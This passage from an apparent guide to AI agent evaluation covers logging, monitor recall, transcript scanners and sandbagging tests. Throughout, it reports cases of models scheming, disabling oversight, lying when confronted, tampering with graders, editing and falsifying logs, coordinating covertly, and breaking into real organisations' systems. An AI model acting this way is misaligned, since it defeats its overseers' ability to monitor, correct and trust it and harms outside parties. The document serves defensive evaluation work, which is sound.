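But if the agents caused the loss, for example by crashing the machine while tampering with the grading software, all 25 missing runs might be real cases. Those runs are 5% of the total, and adding what the monitor could have missed in the other 475 brings the upper limit to about 5.7%. An evaluator who doesn't know why the transcripts are missing should report the limit under each explanation. It helps to check whether the missing runs cluster on particular tasks or ended unusually.

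Evaluators can introduce the same bias by how they choose which transcripts to read. When METR looked for reward hacking on RE-Bench, it began with runs that had abnormally high scores. It found cheating in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and had not produced unusual scores. Reading only the high-scoring runs was a reasonable way to find inflated results, but it would have led METR to badly underestimate how often o3 tried to cheat.

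### Substitutes for reasoning traces

Evaluators who cannot read a model's reasoning can design the test so that the outputs provide some of the same evidence. For example, they can use paired runs that differ only in an incentive or the apparent level of oversight, such as asking the same physics questions with and without a penalty for high scores.

Apollo Research used this design on o1. In 37% of scenarios, the model pursued its developers' goals when it appeared to be under evaluation and switched to its own when it appeared to be deployed with little oversight. Apollo also varied how strongly it instructed o1 to pursue its goal. According to OpenAI, o1 covertly manipulated data in 19% of runs with strong instructions and 6% without them.

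Paired runs can show that a change affects a model's behaviour, but not why. Apollo tested Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and the 17 falsifications occurred with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This puts the upper limit on the falsification rate at 0.015%, less than a tenth of the original rate, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. It could have done so by making the harm clear or by making it more obvious that the task was a test. Paired runs also cannot detect a model that recognises both versions as tests and behaves well in each.

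Evaluators who can't search a model's reasoning for remarks about holding back can still look for sandbagging by checking whether the model fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same type. This pattern can have innocent causes, such as the faulty answer keys in τ-Bench Airline, so evaluators need to find out why each failure occurred. A model could also avoid the pattern by lowering its performance evenly, so that its results resembled those of a weaker model.

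Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can help show whether the model has an ability it didn't use in the evaluation. A few correct solutions may be enough to bring out an existing ability, whereas teaching the skill from scratch would usually take much more training. A sudden improvement therefore suggests that the original score was too low. It doesn't show that the model underperformed deliberately, since the training may have taught it to use the tools or answer in the right format. If the score doesn't improve, the ability may be absent or the training may have been inadequate.

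Evaluators can also plant a shortcut that leaves clear evidence in the action record if an agent uses it. OpenAI built such a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Each task has an authorised target and a separate, vulnerable server that is off limits. An agent can steal the answer by breaking into the server, and the action record shows whether it tried to. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

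The actions are enough to establish Sol's behaviour. Astra's 0% result is harder to interpret. A reader needs the number of runs to turn it into an upper limit, which would be 3% for 100 independent runs. The reader also cannot tell from the actions whether a model left the server alone because it was off limits or because it looked like a trap. OpenAI, which has the reasoning traces, found that both models reasoned about the test itself much more here than in ordinary work. Astra mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built.

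If the part of a trace that would reveal a memorised answer is missing, evaluators can check for memorisation by testing the model on new versions of the task. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have already encountered the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. A much lower score on new tasks suggests memorisation, but it could also mean that they are harder. If the test environment contains a shortcut, new tasks in the same environment will contain it too.

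Sometimes only the developer can read the traces. The evaluator could then write the monitor's instructions and ask the developer to run it on the traces and return a verdict for each run. To measure recall, the evaluator could include runs in which it had told the agent to misbehave, without revealing which ones. Instructed misbehaviour may be easier or harder to detect than spontaneous misbehaviour, so the result would be approximate. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer to run the monitor as agreed. Without seeing the flagged passages, the evaluator could not check a verdict or notice a problem that its instructions didn't cover.

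Activations can provide evidence about what a model recognised but did not write. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, a Claude model. Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular concept in the activations, and a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic found unwritten awareness of being evaluated in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. It found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time when it used another method of putting activations into words.

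These numbers are not reliable estimates of how often a model is aware of being tested without writing it down, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised to check either method against. Even if the model's activations represent being tested, that representation may not have affected what the model did. Finding out whether it did requires changing the activations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

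### How evaluators have worded their conclusions

Evaluators of OpenAI's models have worked with very different amounts of reasoning. The table compares four of their assessments.

| Assessment | Record of reasoning | Main conclusion | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on o1, December 2024 | Short summaries that Apollo prompted the model to write | o1 is capable of basic scheming, but catastrophic results are unlikely | The tests were "not designed to directly assess this risk" |
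| METR on o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Conclusion about sandbagging drawn from outputs | No sign of deliberate sandbagging by o3 | "it wouldn't necessarily be detectable there" |
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning traces in some assessments | GPT-5 is unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities | No "rigorous countermeasures" against sandbagging |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Raw reasoning | The model would not enable fully automated AI research and development | No robust time horizon, and some concerns "impossible to validate" |

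Apollo uses "scheming" to mean covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developers or users. It could firmly conclude that o1 was capable of scheming because it had seen the actions, such as attempts to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of runs. The summaries were weaker evidence. When Apollo confronted o1 about its actions, the model denied them or invented an explanation in 99% of cases, so the absence of a motive from a summary by the same model would be very weak evidence that there was none. Apollo thought catastrophic results were unlikely because the model had limited abilities as an agent, not because it had shown good intentions.

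Outputs can show that a model tampered with its scoring, but not that it sandbagged. For example, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports that METR detected successful tampering in 5 of 24 attempts at one task. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, reliably detecting sandbagging would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. The summary also says that testing a model only after training allows outsiders to give "limited safety assurances".

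METR could conclude more about GPT-5, because a monitor reviewed 789 runs using the reasoning traces and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If the runs were independent and the monitor's recall were 0.49, the upper limit on the sandbagging rate would be about 0.8%. But METR had no measured recall for sandbagging by GPT-5, and a model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most. METR also considered whether GPT-5's abilities followed the existing trend, and it identified at least seven tasks that the model never solved and where METR was confident that the failures reflected real limits.

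METR also listed the assumptions its conclusion depended on and OpenAI's assertions about them. One assumption was that OpenAI had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said that these assertions increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, so they are useful evidence, but METR's conclusion partly depends on their being true. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports METR's view that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine such an evaluation, and that models closer to dangerous capability levels will need stronger methods, perhaps including fine-tuning. METR included a similar list of assumptions in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

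Apollo also had access to GPT-5's reasoning but still found it hard to draw a conclusion about intent. GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, half the rate for o3. But it also regularly reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation, which made it harder to tell whether it was avoiding deception in general or only trying to pass.

METR had the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not choose among its three time-horizon estimates, so more access does not always narrow the range. METR based its conclusion about automated research on its judgement that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It had tested mainly for capability rather than alignment, which it considered less important for limiting the risk from current models.

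METR nevertheless found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal it, METR argued, it would probably also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This argument about recall is only as strong as the similarity between the two kinds of behaviour. A monitor that catches obvious cheating may miss misbehaviour by a model that avoids writing about what it is doing.

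METR says it might be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation couldn't check for this, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points to an Apollo finding that might complicate METR's reassurance. Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, but that doesn't necessarily mean it recognised fewer tests.

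Developers' own assessments can have the same weakness. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and thought its conclusions about the model's tendency to misbehave and the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident". METR argued that the model could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making it obvious. It still considered this unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

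### A worked conclusion about capability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks that would take a human expert a full day. The evaluator gives it 100 different tasks, one attempt each, and it fails all of them.

From the outputs alone, the evaluator can conclude that the model's success rate on tasks like these, with this scaffold and budget, is probably below 3%. This doesn't establish that the model cannot carry out such attacks, because it may have refused, lacked a necessary tool or deliberately underperformed. METR faced this problem with o1. It estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model used the tools incorrectly, and it did not treat the result as a good upper limit on what the model could do with further improvements.

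Now suppose the evaluator has the full transcripts, including the reasoning, and finds that 70 of the 100 failures had causes of this kind. Only 30 attempts were fair tests of the skill, so the upper limit rises to about 10%. The evaluator repairs the scaffold and repeats the 100 tasks. The model fails them all again, this time because it repeatedly chooses attacks that could not work against the target. The limit returns to 3%, but it is now based on 100 fair tests.

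The evaluator could reasonably conclude that, with working tools and this budget, the model probably succeeds at fewer than 3% of such tasks, and that its reasoning contains no sign that it held back. A claim about what the model could do with better tools or further training would need a safety margin. To rule out sandbagging with more confidence, the evaluator would also want a fine-tuning test, because the monitor's recall for sandbagging is unknown.

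### A worked conclusion about intent

The second claim is that a model deliberately gives wrong answers to avoid a penalty for high scores. An evaluator asks it 500 chemistry questions under ordinary instructions and gets 400 correct answers. The evaluator then asks the same questions with a notice that developers will restrict any model that scores above 60%. The number of correct answers falls to 250.

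The model's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower with the notice (95% confidence interval roughly 24 to 36 points), which is strong evidence that the notice affected its answers. This doesn't establish intent, because the model may have interpreted the notice as an instruction to score below 60%, or the extra text may have distracted it. From the outputs alone, the evaluator should write: "The model performs much worse when high scores carry a stated penalty. This is consistent with deliberate underperformance."

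Suppose the full traces then show that in 120 of the 250 wrong answers with the notice, the model worked out the correct answer, mentioned the penalty and submitted something else. None of the 100 wrong answers under ordinary instructions has such a trace. The evaluator can then report that in at least 120 of 500 runs, the model reached the right answer and gave a wrong one, citing the penalty. The number is a minimum because the model may have done the same in other runs without writing about it. The notice produced 150 extra wrong answers, so about 30 remain unexplained.

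If allowed to edit the reasoning, the evaluator could also test whether the model's remarks about the penalty influenced its answers. Apollo Research ran this kind of test on o3's remarks about being evaluated, in a joint project with OpenAI. Removing the remarks raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the chemistry example, the evaluator would delete the remarks about the penalty and let the model continue from there. If the model then submitted the correct answers it had already worked out, the remarks had probably contributed to its original wrong answers.

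If the traces had contained no mention of the penalty, the evaluator would still have to report the 30-point fall without attributing it to a cause.

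## How evaluators choose what to log

In the chemistry example, the evaluator could count 120 runs of deliberate underperformance only because the harness had kept the model's reasoning. Evaluators often can't get such a record later. A provider won't return a summary that the harness didn't request, a harness may delete the agent's virtual computer when the run ends, and developers withdraw models. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to log before the runs start, without knowing what the agent will do.

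Evaluators can choose what to log more reliably if they start from the claim they want to make and work out which records would support it. Deciding to keep everything is less reliable because a harness can save every message an agent wrote and still have no record of the web pages its programs downloaded.

### From the claim to the record

Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing a target for the log analysis and then confirming that the harness has not left out significant parts of the run. An evaluator can turn this advice into a procedure to follow before an evaluation:

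1. State the claim that the evaluation should support.
2. List the behaviours that would make the claim false.
3. Find the place where evidence of each behaviour first appears.
4. Log that place.
5. Test the logging on planted cases, in which the evaluator already knows what happened.

Suppose an evaluator claims that an agent can repair date-handling bugs by itself. The claim would be false if the agent copied the reference solution, looked up a published fix or changed the tests. In the invented leap-year run, evidence of copying first appears at step 5, when the command line returns the contents of the solution file. By the end of step 6, the agent has put the same lines in the library, where they look like its own work. The harness therefore has to save the full result of every tool call. If it cuts long results after a few lines, a reader may see that the agent opened a file but not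 what it contained.

To test the logging, evaluators can replace the model with a short script that carries out a known series of actions, such as opening the reference solution, downloading a page through a background program, editing a test and then crashing. A colleague who hasn't read the script then tries to reconstruct these events from the log. If the colleague can't find the download, the evaluators know they need to record network traffic separately, and they can fix this before paying for any real runs. Testing a monitor on known cases instead measures whether it detects evidence in the log, and no monitor can flag a download that the harness never recorded.

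Sometimes the evidence first appears somewhere the evaluators can't log, such as a hidden reasoning trace. They then have to either make a narrower claim or redesign the test so that the behaviour affects something they can record.

### The minimum record for each behaviour

The table applies the procedure to six behaviours that can undermine a result.

| Behaviour | Minimum record | What a reader could miss without it |
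|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers | Tool calls with full results, and network traffic | A download by a script, when the tool call contains only the script's name |
| Altering the grader | File changes, and the grader's input and decision | That the grader judged something other than the agent's work |
| Refusals counted as failures | The text of the agent's messages, and the reason the run stopped | Whether the agent declined the task, ran out of tokens or crashed |
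| Sandbagging | The reasoning trace, and matched runs without the incentive to underperform | Whether the model could have given the right answer |
| Unsanctioned actions | The state of the environment before and after, stored outside the agent's reach | Side effects that no tool result mentioned |
| Coordination among agents | Messages between runs, with identifiers and times that match across logs | That separate runs were parts of one effort |

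These records are necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, tool calls and network traffic cannot show that the agent memorised an answer in training.

Evaluators can easily overlook the reason a run stopped because it seems like a technical detail. If the log omits both that reason and the agent's messages, a run that ended in a refusal can look the same as one in which the agent tried everything and failed.

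Coordination between agents is the hardest behaviour to record in an ordinary log, because most harnesses treat each run as a separate experiment. If one agent sends another a file, one transcript contains an upload and the other contains a download. A reader can connect the two only if both logs identify the file in the same way and use the same clock.

### What makes a run reconstructable

A run is reconstructable if a reader can work out from the log what the agent received, what it did and how the grader reached its verdict. This is a weaker requirement than repeating the run with the same result, which can be difficult because model outputs are partly random and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since.

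Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* using Inspect, an open-source evaluation platform from AISI. They ran 40 Cybench exercises ten times each. Besides the transcripts, they documented the test conditions. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on actions or time. The agent had a command line and a Python interpreter inside a Linux container, an isolated environment for running programs. The instructions described the tasks as cybersecurity work but did not mention that the agent was being evaluated.

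These details affect how a reader should interpret the score. The agent could submit any number of answers, so a pass might be its first attempt or its fiftieth, and a log that keeps only the last submission wouldn't show which. The wording of the instructions also matters, because a remark about being tested is stronger evidence of evaluation awareness if nobody told the agent about the test.

Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to understand the task, the model's settings, the scaffold, the environment and the agent's context. Together with the grading records that Kirgis and colleagues recommend, this gives a list of what to keep:

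- the full instructions in the form the model received them, including the system prompt and tool descriptions
- the exact versions of the model, scaffold, harness and tasks
- sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), and the reasoning effort
- the limits on tokens, steps and time
- any context that the scaffold or provider dropped, shortened or compressed, and the point at which this happened
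- every sub-agent, with its instructions, its own transcript and the identity of the agent that started it
- errors, crashes and restarts
- the grader's version, input, rubric and decision

Errors belong on this list even when the agent recovers from them, because the model reads their text. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered only later that the path had revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. They could not have discovered this from a log that recorded only that an error had occurred.

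Before analysing their logs, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs. This makes sense for comparing success rates, but an agent's actions can also cause a crash. Evaluators who filter their logs should keep the originals and report how many runs they removed.

If the agent in the Cybench test is a recent Claude model, its provider returns only summaries of its reasoning. The Inspect log can still contain the instructions, tool calls, results, messages, errors, token use and score. The part for the original reasoning text stays empty, and so does the summary if the harness did not request one.

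Without full reasoning traces, some searches of the log become less informative. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners, which search stored transcripts automatically. The scanner for attempts to call unavailable tools would work equally well without the traces because it needs only the tool calls. The scanner for evaluation awareness could search only the messages and summaries, so finding nothing would be weaker evidence than finding nothing in the full traces.

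The harness should also record why the reasoning text is absent, so that a reader doesn't mistake withheld or discarded reasoning for no reasoning.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files can also edit a log file. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents commonly edited the logs they could reach inside their containers during their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those.

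A harness should therefore write its log from outside the container and save each step as it happens, so that a crash cannot erase the latest entries. The log can still be wrong if the harness gets its information from a program that the agent can change. Agents had falsified some tool-call records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although the cases Wijk and colleagues found were only small, obvious tests.

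Evaluators can check one record against a second, independent one. For example, a network device can record the agent's connections, and a target server can keep its own list of the commands it received. An agent would have to alter both records consistently to hide an action, and any disagreement between them would give the evaluators a reason to investigate. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI lists a similar security lesson, that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

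Evaluators can also store a hash of each finished log. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This lets evaluators detect later tampering, but not entries that were false when the harness wrote them.

### Storage, privacy and leaked answers

Text is cheap to store. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had 5 million tokens, at four characters per token, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Analysing them cost far more, an estimated $400,000 or so in AI model credits, or about $300 per transcript. Recordings of network traffic and copies of an agent's disk can be much larger than text, so evaluators may reasonably keep them for a shorter time.

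Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. Transcripts from customer-service or coding agents may contain names, passwords and private messages. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out personal information as a step in preparing a database of logs, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest combining anonymisation with restricted access for independent evaluators.

Evaluators who anonymise a transcript preserve more evidence if they replace each customer's name with its own code throughout than if they replace every name with the word "removed". With the codes, a reader can still tell that the agent opened the wrong customer's file. One compromise is to give most readers an anonymised copy and keep the original under tighter control for a limited period.

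Transcripts also contain test questions and often the answers. Kirgis and colleagues report that some leaderboards, including those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release their logs. This lets outsiders check the results, but later models may train on the solutions or find them online during a test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing logs only for tasks they no longer use.

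Agents may break into a system to get its stored logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for records of other runs on the same benchmark, which might have revealed how the grading worked. A log archive should therefore be unreachable from the test environment, so that agents can't read or change the logs.

### Logging every run thinly or a sample fully

When evaluators can't keep full records of every run, they have to choose between partial records of all the runs and full records of some. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 runs, and a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 200, or about ten runs in total. The evaluators can keep the action records of all 2,000 runs, or they can keep full records, including reasoning traces, of 200 runs chosen at random. Their monitor detects half of the real cases it sees in action records and 90% of those it sees in full records.

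With action records of every run, the monitor would catch five cases on average. The chance that it catches none is:

(1 − 0.005 × 0.5)^2000 ≈ 0.7%

The random sample would contain only one real case on average, and the monitor would catch 0.9. The chance that it catches none is:

(1 − 0.005 × 0.9)^200 ≈ 41%

Thin logging is much better here, even though the monitor is almost twice as good at reading full records. The sample of full records would catch more cases only if the monitor's recall on action records were below 0.09. This can happen because sandbagging on short questions may leave no evidence in the actions. Thin logs of 2,000 runs would then be useless, and the evaluators would need full records of about 670 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a case.

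Evaluators can often avoid this choice by recording everything and deciding later what to delete. Suppose they run the monitor on the action records while they still have the reasoning traces, and it flags 2% of innocent runs. It would flag about 45 runs in total, five of them real cases. If the evaluators keep the full records of these 45 runs and a random 10% of the rest, they will keep about 240 runs containing 5.5 real cases on average, compared with one in a random sample of 200.

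The random 10% is worth keeping because it can reveal behaviour that the monitor misses and gives evaluators something to search when they think of a new question. For all other runs, they should keep at least a short entry with the task, model version, score and reason for stopping, so that later readers know how many runs there were.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The attack tests how well logs work when the designers' assumptions are wrong. On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages called Artifactory, and about 1,200 used it as a message board. Roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack.

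The procedure would have shown in advance that Artifactory, the agents' shared store, was worth logging, even if nobody had predicted that agents would use it as a message board. A score on ExploitGym is meaningful only if a single agent worked on its own target without outside help. Contact with other agents would violate that condition, and evidence of it would first appear in whatever the agents share.

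Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI piecing the events together. The table lists the records they relied on.

| Finding | Records that made it possible | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the message board's contents, with 1.2 million entries | Messages in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services |
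| Roughly 700 agents joined the attack | About 1,300 transcripts, with actions and raw reasoning | Activity lost when containers reset, and the ends of some transcripts |
| The attack grew out of joint projects to cheat the grader | Messages matched to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them | The time of each individual action |
| Most agents that joined wanted information about the grader | Raw reasoning traces | A detailed human check of how an AI model had classified the motives |

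The investigators also tested whether their records were complete. They initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the authors of only three. OpenAI found six in a more detailed search, and later estimated from a larger sample that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

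OpenAI then supplied a new set chosen by a much simpler rule, which included any ExploitGym transcript that contained the board's address. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and another six to a likely agent. Because one message remained untraced, the set could still be missing transcripts from the agents that sent almost 5% of the messages. The test also covers only the main board, so it can't show how much the agents communicated elsewhere.

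The larger set changed the conclusions. With only the 285 transcripts, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they did not yet know about the falsified tool calls. Those transcripts came from a search for known signs of an intrusion, so they were poor evidence of how the intrusion came about, though good for studying the intrusion itself.

Some of the missing information, such as the time of each action, would have been easy to record. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within the available time and computing resources. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in the output of a command. When they tested this method on 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds,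 but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. Errors that large can reverse the apparent order of two events, which matters for working out which agent influenced another.

When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and its recent activity disappeared from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning on messages it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased around 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A harness that saved each step outside the container and marked every reset would have preserved this activity.

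The reasoning traces mattered most for understanding the agent's motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. The company inferred that the agent had expected to find the benchmark's datasets and reference solutions at Hugging Face. It was relying on evidence from its side of the attack, where investigators had recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to Dubach's account of the incident.

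Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but they think the main aim was to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts overlap. The grader was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not inspect these classifications in detail, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Hugging Face could not have distinguished these motives from the agents' actions alone, because an agent with either motive would have broken into the same servers.

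Many agents assumed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their effort into getting around that check. OpenAI's configuration did not include one. A reader who had the agents' reasoning but not the grader's settings might have concluded that the evaluation was much stricter than it was.

Neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could fill the gaps by rerunning the agents. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of them, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

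OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. More detailed logs would not have fixed this, so evaluators also need to decide in advance which entries should trigger an alert, who receives it and whether it stops the run.

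### Anthropic's review of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found all three in its stored transcripts. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

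Anthropic still had the April evidence because it had kept its old logs. If it had deleted transcripts after 60 days, that evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it. The three organisations might not have raised the alarm either, since two of them had not noticed the access (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

Sampling would probably have failed too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). If each of the three incidents took place in a single run, a random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them. A 10% sample would have missed all three 73% of the time. For harm this rare and serious, evaluators need at least the action record of every run.

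Tool calls and their results can show that an agent reached a real system, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model thought that system was. Mexico Business News reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. That conclusion depends mainly on the text the models wrote. A log of their actions without that text would have left open the possibility that they had knowingly attacked real organisations.

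The review looked specifically for internet access, so it could easily have missed unsanctioned actions that stayed inside the test environment. It also came about three months after the earliest breach, although the evidence had been in storage the whole time. Evaluators might have found the problem before involving any model by planting a test case, in which a script inside the test environment tries to open an outside web page. If the script succeeds, the environment is not sealed, and if the attempt doesn't appear in the log, the evaluators also need to fix their logging.

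## How transcripts are searched and the searches checked

Even if a stored log contains evidence of a breach, as Anthropic's did, someone has to read it, or have a program read it, and check whether a particular thing happened.

Reading every transcript by hand is no longer practical. In an early study of its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI had 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough to catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating. At the 0.3% rate it found on Cybench, a reader who picks 50 transcripts at random has an 86% chance of seeing no cases.

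Evaluators search transcripts with scanners. A scanner is a fixed question or rubric that a language model applies to many transcripts after the runs. Like any monitor, a scanner can miss cases and raise false alarms, so evaluators have to measure its recall and false-positive rate before they can interpret its flags.

### Seven steps for one question

Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, divide transcript analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the research question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results. Suppose evaluators have 10,000 transcripts of bug-repair runs like the leap-year one and want to know whether the agent used a leaked answer.

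Reviewers first decide the purpose of the search. To correct the benchmark score, they need to find only successful uses of a leaked answer, but to learn what the agent tends to do, they also need to find failed attempts.

Next, the evaluators put the transcripts into a database they can filter by task, model and score. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding information that the transcripts lack, such as written solutions when the analysis is about shortcuts. Here the evaluators would add the reference solution for each bug.

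To explore the logs, evaluators read some transcripts themselves. A random sample is useful, as are successful runs with suspiciously few steps and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Evaluators should read a few transcripts in full. For others, it may be enough to read the beginning and end, or the five messages on either side of an interesting event.

Exploration often shows that the obvious search won't work. When Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores on their cybersecurity exercises, they read some transcripts and found agents refusing steps as too dangerous. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because the models phrased them in many different ways. A search for the name of the solution folder could likewise miss an agent that found a copy of the solution somewhere else.

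The evaluators can now refine the question into signals that a reader could find in a transcript. "Used a leaked answer" might become "a tool result contained the reference solution, and the submitted repair follows it". They also have to decide what to do with borderline cases. A rubric for the invented search could look like this:

| Label | Definition | Borderline case that belongs here |
|---|---|---|
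| Not seen | No tool result contained the solution | The agent listed the folder but never opened the file |
| Seen only | The agent saw the solution, but its repair does not follow it | The agent opened the file after finishing its own repair |
| Used | The agent saw the solution, and its repair follows it | The agent copied the lines and renamed the variables |
| Other | The answer came from a source that the rubric doesn't cover | The agent found the fix on a public website |

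To develop the scanner, they combine this rubric with instructions for applying it and try it on a few transcripts. The instructions need to make clear that the model's job is to grade the transcript, because Dubois and colleagues found that their scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise instead. They recommend asking the scanner for an explanation before the label, and for the numbers of the relevant messages. Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and message numbers let a person check quickly.

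Evaluators validate the scanner by comparing its labels with labels from people. They choose transcripts from every category of the rubric, including ones the scanner passed, and the human raters label them without seeing the scanner's output. It's best to use transcripts that played no part in writing the rubric, since a rubric adjusted to fit particular transcripts will do well on them.

Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal scanner on 400 samples and report an F1 score of 0.998. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The scanner also chose the right one of four refusal labels 99.0% of the time. These scores are high, but refusals are easier to recognise than most misbehaviour, and a single researcher supplied the human labels. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. After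 reviewing the results, the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned a task as unsolvable. They then checked the revised scanner against the same validation set, which had already influenced the rubric.

Finally, the evaluators use the results to correct the pass rate. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 runs passed, and reviewers confirm that the agent used a leaked answer in 90 runs, 80 of which passed. Scoring those 80 as failures lowers the pass rate from 60% to 59.2%. It is harder to tell whether leaked answers help agents succeed, because agents may look for them mainly on difficult tasks. Runs with leaks could then pass less often than the rest even though the leaks helped. Comparing runs of the same task reduces this problem.

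Evaluators can use existing software for some of this work. Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel, asks again when a model's answer has the wrong format, and compares the results with human labels. CAISI helped shape its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Transluce's Docent is more for exploration. It helps people find broken tasks, faults in the scaffold and unexpected behaviour, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. It identified the missing software packages that, once installed, raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. Transect, a newer open-source tool, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

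### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent used a leaked answer in 1% of the 10,000 runs, and the scanner catches 90% of those runs but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

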